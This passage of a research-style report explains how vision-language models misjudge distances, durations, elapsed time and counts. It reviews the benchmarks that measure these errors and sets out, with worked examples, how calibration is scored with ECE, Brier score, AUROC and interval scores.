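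When a model like LLaVA-1.6 gives the same distance for two photographs of a room taken from different positions, the match is almost no evidence that the distance is right, because the model would probably have given that number for many other rooms. Asking twice about one picture adds almost no evidence either, since o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly repeated their wrong answers on VLMBias.

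### Which gaps have narrowed

In the November 2025 version of their paper, Cai and colleagues tested the same models on eight spatial benchmarks. They found that GPT-5 had the best average and matched people on measurement and on relations within a single view. They urge caution about the match with people, partly because people scored unusually low on one of the benchmarks. On questions that require a change of viewpoint, the best models remained far behind people, by as much as 80 points on some tasks in MMSI-Bench.

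The overall gap between people and the best model on VSI-Bench had shrunk from 33 points in December 2024 to 21. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest score, 57.9, ahead of GPT-5 at 55.0. But the overall score combines numerical questions, some of which people find difficult, with multiple-choice questions that they find easy. On the multiple-choice questions alone, after an adjustment for guessing, people scored 95.1, GPT-5 36.3 and Qwen3-8B 22.1. Much of the apparent closeness to people therefore comes from tasks on which people are imprecise. Training on large spatial datasets may have helped some models with those tasks in particular.

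Models had made no comparable progress on MMSI-Bench by that date. GPT-5 scored 41.8%, less than a point above OpenAI's earlier o3, and people still scored 55 points higher. These figures describe models from 2025, and several generations have appeared since.

For their main comparison, Cai and colleagues instructed the models to choose the most plausible option when uncertain and never to refuse. This makes the scores easier to compare, but a wrong answer under this instruction is not evidence that the model would have answered confidently in ordinary use.

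Models have improved fastest on BabyVision, a set of 388 puzzles that Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) published in January. The puzzles rely as little as possible on language or knowledge, and many resemble those in children's activity books. They test four skills: spatial perception, telling similar shapes apart, following lines and paths, and completing patterns. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7, compared with 94.1 for adults, and was also well behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. On puzzles that involve tracing tangled lines from end to end, it scored 13.2 and adults scored 89.5.

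By August, Alibaba's Qwen team had reported a score of 65.7 for its open model Qwen3.8-27B. The score was 85.6 with a tool that the results table calls "CI", presumably a code interpreter that lets the model crop, enlarge and measure the picture. By November, reported scores also included 76.3 for Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released in July according to Fortune (2026), and 82.0 for the much larger Qwen3.8-Max. The Qwen3.8-Max score must be for the version that Alibaba hosts, because Qwen says the downloadable version accepts only text. These scores can be safely compared only between models that had the same tools, since CI alone raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by about 20 points.

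The gap to adults on BabyVision has thus fallen from 44 points to about 28 without the tool and under 9 with it. It is less certain that the models now see better in general. Without the tool, Qwen3.8-27B more than doubled the BabyVision score of Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, which scored 28.9. But it gained only three points on ERQA, a test of the visual reasoning a robot needs, rising from 62.5 to 65.5, and less than two on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday scenes. If it had become much better at judging positions and shapes of every kind, it would probably have gained more on ERQA, where it still had plenty of room to improve. Much of the progress seems more likely to be specific to puzzles like those in BabyVision.

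## Errors about duration and elapsed time

Suppose a user uploads a video of someone making soup and asks how long the cook stirred it and whether the salt went in before the onions. The user then sends two photographs of the pot and asks how much time passed between them, and finally asks how long the conversation has lasted. Each of these four questions about time requires different evidence.

| Judgment | Evidence needed | What a model usually receives |
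|---|---|---|
| How long an event in a video lasted | When it began and ended | A selection of frames, often with a time written beside each |
| What order things happened in | A view of each event, in sequence | Frames in the right order, though brief events may be missing |
| How much time separates two images | A visible change, and knowledge of how fast such changes happen | The two images; the knowledge has to come from training |
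| How much real time has passed in a conversation | A clock, or uninterrupted input | Often neither, unless the software supplies the time |

Judgments about the order and length of events in a video are perceptual, since anyone can settle them by watching it. Estimating the time between two images, like estimating a distance in metres, takes background knowledge, because the images show a change but not how quickly it happened. A model with no clock and no continuous input can't perceive the length of a conversation, and ChatGPT had neither when it gave a time for Husk's run.

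### What falls between the frames

Frame sampling limits the information a model gets about time. Suppose a system takes one frame a second, and a cook in the video taps her spoon on a pot for 0.4 seconds. The tap appears in a frame only if it begins less than 0.4 seconds before the next frame, which happens about 40% of the time. At five frames a second, the tap would always appear in two frames. Many systems also cap the total number of frames. If a system spreads 64 frames over a 30-minute video, the frames are about 28 seconds apart, and the tap has about a 1 in 70 chance of appearing in one.

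Sampling also makes it harder to tell how long an event lasted, even when the model sees it. If the cook is stirring in three consecutive frames, one second apart, she stirred for at least two seconds. But she may have started just after the previous frame and stopped just before the next one, so she could have stirred for almost four seconds. If the frames are 28 seconds apart, she could have stirred for anywhere from 56 seconds to nearly two minutes. Analyzing the frames more closely won't narrow this range unless they contain another clue, such as a kitchen clock.

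*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) tests how well models handle brief events. The benchmark has 1,000 videos, each with a question that depends on a short event, such as a ball changing direction. None of the questions is about how long an event lasted, but a model that misses an event can't time it. In a sample of 300 videos, the researchers marked 609 events, 87.7% of which lasted a second or less.

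People answered 84.33% of a sample of the questions correctly. The best of 34 models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%. At one frame a second, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 20.4%. The scoring is strict, since a multiple-choice answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right option no matter how the options are ordered.

Accuracy fell as videos got longer. Seed-2.0-Pro stayed above 41% on videos under 20 seconds, but scored 33.73% on those of 20 to 60 seconds and 4.76% on those over three minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested at eight frames a second, scored 40.77% on videos of 5 to 10 seconds, 28.99% on those of 20 to 60 seconds, and 4.76% on those over three minutes. Both 4.76% scores are very uncertain because there were few videos over three minutes (one right answer in 21 would give 4.76%).

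Some of this decline probably comes from the frame limit. In the tests with denser sampling, models that received still frames got at most 128, enough for 16 seconds of video at eight frames a second. Spread over three minutes, 128 frames are 1.4 seconds apart, so a half-second event would fall between frames almost two times in three.

More frames helped some models but not others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 38.3% at five frames a second, then slipped to about 36% at eight and sixteen. The open model Qwen3.5-27B gained less than two points even at sixteen. For 300 of the questions, Liu and colleagues had two people examine the frames that open models received at eight frames a second. The reviewers judged the frames sufficient to answer 278 to 291 of the questions, depending on the model, yet the models got only 21.2% to 31.6% of those right. Missing frames therefore can't be the main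 cause of these models' errors.

### The same scene with different timing

A model can sometimes answer a question about time without using any information about time. If a frame shows a person holding a cup to their lips, "drinking" is a good guess whatever happens next. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark designed to rule out such guesses. Each of its 600 items has two videos with nearly identical people, objects and background, and two questions whose right answers are reversed from one video to the other. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second.

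A model that looks only at the objects will give the same answer for both videos, so it will get half of the individual answers right but never all four in an item. Li and colleagues therefore count an item as correct only if all four answers are right, which guessing would achieve one time in sixteen. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the models at 48.2%, followed by GPT-5 at 46.3%, while people scored 98.2%. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.2% of the individual answers right, so scoring each answer separately would have hidden much of the problem. The difference was even larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got 59.2% of the answers right but only 13.6% of the items.

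The questions about how an event unfolds cover duration, speed, direction, repetition, force and the size of a movement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.3% on this group and GPT-5 scored 32.4%, compared with 49.5% and 58.3% on recognising which event took place. The group includes fairly coarse judgments, such as whether something was brief or long. The main test used one frame a second, which may make shaking hard to tell from holding still, but more frames and more reasoning made little difference, with GPT-5 gaining only 3.3 points.

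*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpookyBench, an earlier and more extreme test of the same idea. Every frame of its videos looks like random noise, and a word or shape becomes visible only when the frames play in sequence. People recognised over 98% of the hidden content, and the models recognised none. Few real videos are like this, so TimeBlind is better evidence about ordinary use.

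### Reading the time instead of perceiving it

Many video models receive written timestamps with their frames. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's model gets a text label such as "3.0 seconds" before each small group of frames. If the soup video shows stirring from the frame labelled 12.0 to the frame labelled 47.0, the model can answer "35 seconds" by recognising the stirring and subtracting one label from the other, without any sense of how long 35 seconds is.

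When a video's frames are labelled with times, a correct duration shows that the model found roughly the right frames and subtracted correctly. This is fine for most users, who only want the right number, but the same model may be unable to time events in videos without labels.

*TimeLens* (2025) compared several ways of telling a model when each frame occurred and found that writing the actual time in front of each frame worked best. Frame numbers are simpler, but they don't show how much time separates the frames. *VidToC* (2026) found that written times helped a model locate events even without further training.

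They can also lead to a new kind of error. TimeLens-8B was trained to state when events occur, using videos no longer than 500 seconds. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026) examined its answers about longer videos for times of 1,000 seconds or more. In 273 of 489 cases, the model's answer was about a tenth of the true time, as if 1,065 seconds had become 106.5. The labels in its input had four digits before the decimal point, but none of its training answers did. If a model makes this mistake with both the start and the end of an event, a 50-second event appears to last five seconds.

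Even correct labels measure time in the video, which may differ from time in the world. A two-second jump shown at quarter speed takes up eight seconds of video, so subtracting the labels gives eight seconds. To notice the difference, a model has to judge whether the movement looks natural. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) tests this separately on 111 videos whose playback speed is known. The human experts in that test adjusted each video until the motion looked right, which took about 40 seconds on average.

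### Durations in seconds

Tests that ask a model to state a duration and then score the number are hard to find. Most tests instead offer a choice of answers or ask when an event started and ended.

Cui, Geng and colleagues (2026) score stated durations in *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present*. Their benchmark, StreamRecall, has 4,983 questions about 462 videos of cooking, toy assembly and other activities, and accepts a duration within 15% of the true value. Six open models scored between 33.6% and 46.3% on the category that covers durations, gaps between events and comparisons. The best of them, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 52.1% across all categories. Cui and colleagues don't report separately how often stated durations were too long or too short.

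The 15% limit is hard to meet because the models received so few frames. The videos average almost 18 minutes, and each model got at most 128 frames, so for a question at the end of an average video, the frames are about 8 seconds apart. An event that appears in seven consecutive frames lasted between six and eight of these gaps, and an answer of 6.9 gaps is within 15% of both extremes. An event that appears in six frames lasted between five and seven gaps, and no single answer is within 15% of both. Using the frames alone, a model can therefore reliably meet the limit only for events of about a minute or more. For shorter events, it needs other clues or some luck.

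The direction of the errors is even less well documented. *TOGA* (2025), which introduces a model that gives start and end times with its answers, reports that predicted events began slightly early and ended slightly late on average, which would make them a little too long. But individual errors went in both directions about equally often.

### The time between two images

Two photographs usually have no time labels, so a model has to judge the time between them from what changed. *Chronological Blindness* (Goswami and Deep, 2026) tested this in June with a benchmark called CHRONOSIGHT. Its 1,000 items cover eight kinds of process, including ripening fruit, rusting metal, construction and human ageing. In the interval task, a model sees two stages of one process and chooses whether minutes, hours, days, weeks, months or years separate them. The table gives the best result among eight open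 models on each of the benchmark's five tasks.

| Task | People | Best model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between two images | 0.710 | 0.250 | 0.17 |
| Which of five stages one image shows | 0.915 | 0.235 | 0.20 |
| Putting four images in order | 0.970 | 0.313 | 0 |
| Whether four images run forwards or backwards | 0.970 | 0.615 | 0.50 |
| Which of four images shows a different process | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.25 |

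The ordering score compares every pair of images and runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. A score of 0.313 means that Qwen2.5-VL-7B put about four of the six pairs in the right order on average, where guessing would give three. The model was good at picking out the image from a different process, so it could apparently tell rust from fruit, but it had much more trouble telling early rust from late rust.

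On the interval task, four of the eight models scored exactly 24.5%. Each most likely gave the same answer to every question, much as LLaVA-1.6 gave the same distance for more than half of its pairs of objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored zero, but Goswami and Deep say in one place that its answers were in an unreadable format and in another that they were readable but always wrong, so it is safer not to draw conclusions from that score.

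CHRONOSIGHT provides little evidence about real photographs, because a program drew all its images from simple shapes and colours. Rusting metal is shown as a rectangle that turns from silver to brown, and a street getting busier is shown by adding circles. The researchers set a rule for each process that determines the correct interval. That may be why people did worst on this task, since a drawing of a half-finished building doesn't show whether the work took weeks or months.

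The models are also small, and Goswami and Deep mention preliminary signs that commercial ones do much better. *Can Multimodal LLMs do Visual Temporal Understanding and Reasoning?* (2025), by Imam, Lyu and Aji, supports this with results from an earlier benchmark, TemporalVQA. GPT-4o chose the right interval between two images about 70% of the time, from options ranging from seconds to years. It did worse at putting video frames in order, scoring about 49% on a measure that required consistent answers.

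Models make some use of the order of frames. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the frames of the Moment-Video clips, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 27.3% to 19.4%. On counting questions it fell by about half, from 21.4% to 11.0%. Shuffling did not lower accuracy on questions about whether something happened at all, as one would expect, since a single frame can be enough to answer them.

### Time passing during a conversation

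A model that works in turns gets no sign of a pause unless the software adds the time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that while a model is writing, it could in principle estimate the elapsed time from the number of tokens it has produced, but only if it knew how fast it was producing them. That speed depends on the hardware and the network, and Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that models normally have no access to it.

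Garikaparthi gave four models 68 text tasks and asked them to estimate, in seconds, how long they would take. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's 3.6 times too long, while two small open models tended to underestimate. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o still estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. The two larger models seem to base their estimates on how long such work takes people, just as ChatGPT gave Husk a believable time for a runner.

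Newer models make the same kind of error on longer jobs. *Your agents are not time aware* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that write and run programs on their own. On tasks they completed successfully, Anthropic's Fable 5 predicted 3.1 times the actual duration and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 9.9 times. In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict around an hour and a half, whatever the task. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its predictions were about four times too long.

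The agents were far better at reporting how long a finished job had taken, mostly because they could look it up. With a tool that returned the elapsed time, they were almost always right. Without it, they were off by only a few percent, since their working logs were full of timestamps. Their estimates were much worse when the researchers gave the models only a transcript of the job, and removing every mention of time from the transcript doubled the remaining errors.

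Giving a model the time doesn't ensure that the model acts on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) tested whether models take elapsed time into account as people do when deciding whether to use a tool. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model's adjusted rate of agreement with people's decisions exceeded 65%. The paper also tested stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed". Most models didn't improve, and the rest gained four points at most.

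Models that take in sound continuously might be able to track time without a clock. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, built one such model, TML-Interaction-Small, and wrote its own tests of time awareness. The company reports that no existing model could meaningfully perform these tests, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*.

Recorded sound offers some evidence about whether models have a stable sense of pace. *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abbood, Fu and Collier, 2026) first tested 21 models on well-known tunes played at a normal speed of 320 milliseconds per note. None could reliably name the tunes unaided, but seven did well enough after hearing labelled examples to be tested at speeds from 40 milliseconds to 3.6 seconds per note. People typically recognise such tunes between 160 milliseconds and 1.28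 seconds per note, and at slower speeds they hear separate notes instead of a melody.

The seven models mostly did best at about the speed of the examples, and their best speed shifted when the researchers changed the speed of the examples. The models' limits depended largely on what they had just heard, whereas a person's limits are fairly stable. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, with about 80% accuracy even at 3.6 seconds per note, though it may have worked out the notes one by one. All seven did poorly when notes were shorter than 160 milliseconds. Abbood and colleagues suggest that this is because many models process sound in chunks of about that length. If so, the failure is similar to missing an event that falls between two video frames.

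## What a model's confidence is and how its calibration is measured

The errors described so far would do less harm if the model's output indicated uncertainty. But a model's "confidence" can mean several things, which don't always match.

### Four kinds of confidence

Suppose a model looks at a photograph of five cups and answers "four". Its token probability is the probability it assigned to "four" when answering. Anyone running an open model can read this number, but many commercial systems don't provide it.

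Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%". The model generates this figure like any other text, so it need not measure anything inside the model. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that text models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The models may have been imitating how people talk about confidence.

Sample agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words. If eight answers out of ten are "four", the agreement is 80%. This measure works with any model, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer.

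Most users see none of these numbers and judge a model's confidence by its tone. "There are four cups" sounds more confident than "I can see four, but one may be hidden". ChatGPT sounded certain when it answered Husk, although it never gave a percentage.

These signals can disagree about a single answer. Shown a picture of three baseball players, the open model LLaVA-1.5 answered "Four" with a token probability of 92%. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, report that the model was likely to switch between "Four" and "Three" when sampled repeatedly, which lowers its sample agreement. The model's attention (the weight it gave to each part of the picture) formed three separate clusters. The researchers conclude that the model had picked out the three players but then produced the wrong word, although the clusters may not correspond to the players.

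The switching is a little puzzling, because if the number is the first word of the answer, a word with a probability of 92% should come up about 92 times in 100. The study's usual sampling settings would make it come up even more often, because they keep only the most likely words whose probabilities together reach 90%, and "Four" reaches that alone. The switching may have come from samples with more randomness, or from other words written before the number, which change the probability of what follows. The case shows that two measures of confidence can disagree, but it is weak evidence about how often they do.

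Different signals of a model's confidence can agree and all be misleading. On VLMBias, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept repeating wrong answers and stated high confidence in them.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A single answer can't show this, because it is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore collect many answers and sort them into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width. In each group, they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

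ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, and accₖ and confₖ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 counting questions. It answers 60 with 95% confidence and gets 55% of them right, and answers the other 40 with 65% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.40 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26. On average, the model's confidence is 26 percentage points away from its accuracy.

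ECE does not measure the direction of each gap, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. Some researchers therefore also report a signed average of the gaps. In this example, confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups, so the signed average is also 26 points.

The Brier score works on single answers and needs no groups:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.9025 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 65% adds 0.4225. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being right. The model in the example scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50% confidence every time.

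AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence ranks the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (W + T / 2) / (R × F)

R and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers, W is the number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, and T is the number of ties. The example has 57 right answers and 43 wrong ones, which makes 2,451 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 528 of them, and 1,275 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.48. This is slightly worse than the 0.5 that guessing would give, because the model's 95% answers were right a little less often than its 65% answers.

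A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The table compares three models that each get 57 of 100 counts right.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60 counts (33 right), 65% on 40 (24 right) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 57% on every count | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 counts (45 right), 24% on 50 (12 right) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

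The model whose confidence is always 57% is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from that confidence which counts to check. The model in the last row has the same ECE and is far more useful, because checking its 50 low-confidence counts would catch 38 of its 43 errors.

Calibration also depends on the questions. Average accuracy on CounterCount is 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. A model with those accuracies that always stated 92% confidence would have an ECE of almost zero on the ordinary pictures and about 0.43 on the altered ones. A good ECE on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice when something is unusual.

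### Which signals predict a right answer

A second paper on the same models and data, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), compares how well several signals predict whether an answer is correct. The models are LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, all open and fairly small. The table gives each signal's AUROC on 1,000 questions from the POPE test, each about whether a particular object is in a picture.

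| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token probability | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Mann and colleagues found no support for the common assumption that an answer is more trustworthy when the model's attention is concentrated on the relevant part of the picture. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of attention clusters and −0.012 for how widely attention was spread. Even a classifier trained on attention from every layer of LLaVA-1.5 reached an AUROC of only 0.725.

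Attention still affects the answer. When the researchers hid the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. But a model can attend to the right region and still misread it. In one picture of a dog on a surfboard, PaliGemma's attention was tightly focused, but it answered that the dog had no collar when a red one was plainly visible. The token probability was 54.6%, which in this case indicated some doubt.

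Token probability was almost useless on POPE but much better on some other tests. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, its AUROC was 0.89 for both PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, but only 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5. A company that tested token probability on one kind of question could therefore badly misjudge how well it works on another.

Sample agreement worked well on POPE, where Mann and colleagues report that 90.8% of answers were right when all ten samples agreed. The same rule would have failed on VLMBias, because sampling reveals an error only when the model's answers vary. If the model's prior produces "four legs" every time, all ten samples will agree on the wrong answer.

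The best signal on two of the three models was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. A probe requires access to that internal activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. However, token probability beat the probe on VQAv2 in two of the three models. The exact values are also somewhat uncertain, because the two papers report different probe results for PaliGemma on the LLaVA-Bench test (0.738 and 0.834).

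### Calibration on images and video

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) gives a real example of low ECE without useful confidence. It compares a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M, both meant for phones and other small devices. Each model answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2 and described 2,000 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection.

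Erol measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Using the geometric mean keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they have more tokens.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was about 99.9% confident in almost every answer. On VQAv2 it was right 55.6% of the time, so its ECE was 0.443. On the photo descriptions it was right 91% of the time, and its ECE fell to 0.087. The ECE fell because more answers were marked right, not because the model had become better at judging them. The marking was also very lenient, because a description passed if it shared one meaningful word with the reference caption. Stricter marking would have raised the ECE. Tiny differences in confidence beyond the third decimal place might still carry some information, but a user who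 saw "99.9%" beside every answer couldn't use it to tell which answers were right.

SmolVLM2-500M, by contrast, was underconfident in its descriptions. 92.2% of them passed, but most of its confidence scores were between 37% and 63%, which gave an ECE of 0.431. A photograph can be described well in many ways, so each word may have a modest probability even when the description is right. The model was overconfident on VQAv2, where answers are short, with an accuracy of 47.8% and an ECE of 0.228. A rule that showed only answers with confidence above 70% would show all of Qwen's errors and hide most of SmolVLM2's acceptable descriptions.

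The two models also made somewhat different errors. Erol had GPT-4o sort 100 wrong answers from each model on VQAv2. Of these, 19 of SmolVLM2's and 24 of Qwen's were on questions about counting or spatial relations. Excluding these and other hard-to-classify errors, GPT-4o classed 20.4% of Qwen's remaining errors and 4.2% of SmolVLM2's as plausible guesses based on what such scenes usually contain. This sorting is rough because GPT-4o saw only the text, not the pictures. If it is right, users would find the larger model's errors harder to spot, since more of them sound plausible and all come with near-total confidence.

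A model's confidence should also fall when its inputs contradict each other. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests this with 255 questions about 27 things, such as a barking dog or a guitar, that a model can recognise from video, sound or text. In the original version of each question, all three inputs are about the same thing. The researchers replaced one, two or all three with material about something else, which gives eight versions of each question, including the original. They made one set with real recordings and another with AI-generated ones, or 4,080 items in total.

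Confidence fell much less than accuracy. On the AI-generated set, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% when all the inputs matched to 60.0% when all three had been replaced, but its average token probability fell only from 99.7% to 96.9%. Across the eight models whose token probabilities the researchers could obtain, ECE ranged from 12.3% to 23.7% on that set and reached 25.5% on the real recordings.

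Each question included an option to decline. When all three inputs had been replaced, human annotators judged that about 98% of the questions had no supported answer, but the models declined between roughly 14% and 81% of the time. The scoring is more debatable when two inputs have been replaced, because the video, sound and text can then show three different things. The annotators still nearly always marked the original answer as right, presumably because the replacements rarely matched any of the options, but a model might reasonably decline.

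These ECE figures also reflect factual knowledge, not just perception. To answer a question about the number of strings on a guitar, a model must recognise the guitar and know how many strings guitars have.

Asking the models to reason step by step worsened ECE for five of the eight models. On the AI-generated set, Phi-4's ECE rose from 20.1% to 34.6%. ECE fell for VITA-1.5, from 17.9% to 8.9%, and for GPT-4o-mini, from 23.7% to 19.9%, and barely changed for Gemini 2.5. This split may be partly due to how the researchers measured confidence. They compared only the probabilities of the five answer options for the five models that got worse, and used the ordinary token probability for the other three.

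When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the token probability of its answer may mostly measure whether it copies out its own conclusion. A model that has just written "so the answer must be B" will give "B" a very high probability, however poor the reasoning was. Two Qwen models averaged 100.0% confidence after reasoning, whether or not the inputs matched.

HumbleBench tests whether a model can reject wrong answers, without using confidence scores. In *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo draft questions about photographs, then checked and corrected them by hand. This left 22,831 questions, each with a "None of the above" option. They have since added results for newer models. The strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, chose that option in only about 52% of the cases where it was right,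 and GPT-5 did so in 38%. On a smaller sample, five people did so in 67.5% of cases, though they were less accurate than the best models when one of the other options was right.

Tong and colleagues also told 20 open models to be cautious. The models then chose "None of the above" more often when it was right (37% of cases, up from 26%), but they also rejected a correct option more often (11%, up from 5%). The instruction made them more likely to reject the options, but no better at telling when to do so. Similarly, if an overconfident model took 20 points off every confidence figure it stated, its ECE could improve a great deal while its AUROC stayed the same.

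### Better calibration on text

Some recent models are well calibrated on text questions. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions cover calculation, spatial puzzles described in words, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

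Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367.

The two leading models roughly matched the volunteer on the Brier score. Their lead of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same model, and one volunteer can't represent people in general. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, not just calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%, but the volunteer had the best ECE of all, 0.053, compared with 0.086 for Gemini and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6.

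These results don't show whether the same models are well calibrated about what they see. The wording of a text question often indicates how hard it is, so a model can learn to give low confidence on kinds of questions it usually gets wrong, such as the colour of a kiosk or the fifth word of a chapter. But "How many legs does this animal have?" is worded the same whether the animal has four legs or five. To lower its confidence on the harder pictures, the model has to detect something unusual in the image, which it may fail to do if it has misread the image.

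The multiple-choice format also helps, because the instructions told the models that 25% meant a random guess. Someone who asks how many people are in a crowd has no such reference point to give. The models that stated high confidence on VLMBias, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were not tested here, so the contrast between the two benchmarks could partly reflect progress between model generations. A fair comparison would give the same models text and image questions of similar difficulty. ffrench-Constant and colleagues list multimodal models among their plans for future work.

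### Ranges for numerical estimates

A percentage alone is an awkward measure of confidence for many perceptual judgments. If a model estimates with 90% confidence that a keyboard is 2.9 metres from a TV, the percentage is hard to interpret, because the distance is almost certainly not exactly 2.9 metres. A range is clearer, such as "between 2.2 and 3.4 metres, with 90% confidence". If the model is well calibrated, about 90% of such ranges should contain the true value over many estimates.

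In an early test on pictures, reported in *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) showed 39 photographs taken in Japan to GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision in December 2023 and asked about places, dishes and numbers of objects. Both models were overconfident when asked to give their confidence as a percentage. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time but had an average confidence of 62.6%, while Gemini was right 50.0% of the time but had an average confidence of 88.4%. Their ECEs were 11.3% and 38.4%.

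The researchers then asked for 95% ranges on a few of the counting questions. None of the ten ranges they list, five from each model, contains the true number. For a photograph of 23 lamps, GPT-4V gave 12 to 22 and Gemini gave 15 to 19. For five octopuses, both gave 1 to 1, which leaves no room for error. If the ranges were well calibrated, usually at most one of the ten would have missed. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro call this part of their work a proof of concept because it used only six questions. Both models are now long out of date.

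A larger test on text found the same tendency. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models for rough numerical estimates with 99% confidence intervals. On average, only 65% of the intervals contained the true value. Their benchmark, FermiEval, is a good template for a visual test because it also scores how narrow the intervals are. Otherwise, a model could score well by always giving very wide intervals.

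The Winkler interval score combines both requirements:

Winkler score = (U − L) + (2 / α) × D

U and L are the upper and lower ends of the range, and D is how far the true value lies outside it, or zero if it lies inside. For a 95% range, α is 0.05, so each unit of D adds 40 points to the score. Lower scores are better. GPT-4V's range for the lamps was 10 wide and missed the true value by 1, so it scores 50. Gemini's was 4 wide and missed by 4, so it scores 164. A range from 15 to 30 would have scored 15, and a range from 0 to 200, which is safe but too wide to be useful, would have scored 200.

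For perception, such a test should also include pictures in which the usual number is wrong, since a range of "4 to 4" legs is accurate for ordinary dogs. It should score relative errors, as VSI-Bench does. It also needs hundreds of questions for each kind of judgment. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 100 ranges at 90% confidence, the number containing the true value would often be anywhere from 84 to 96, so a small test can catch only gross overconfidence.

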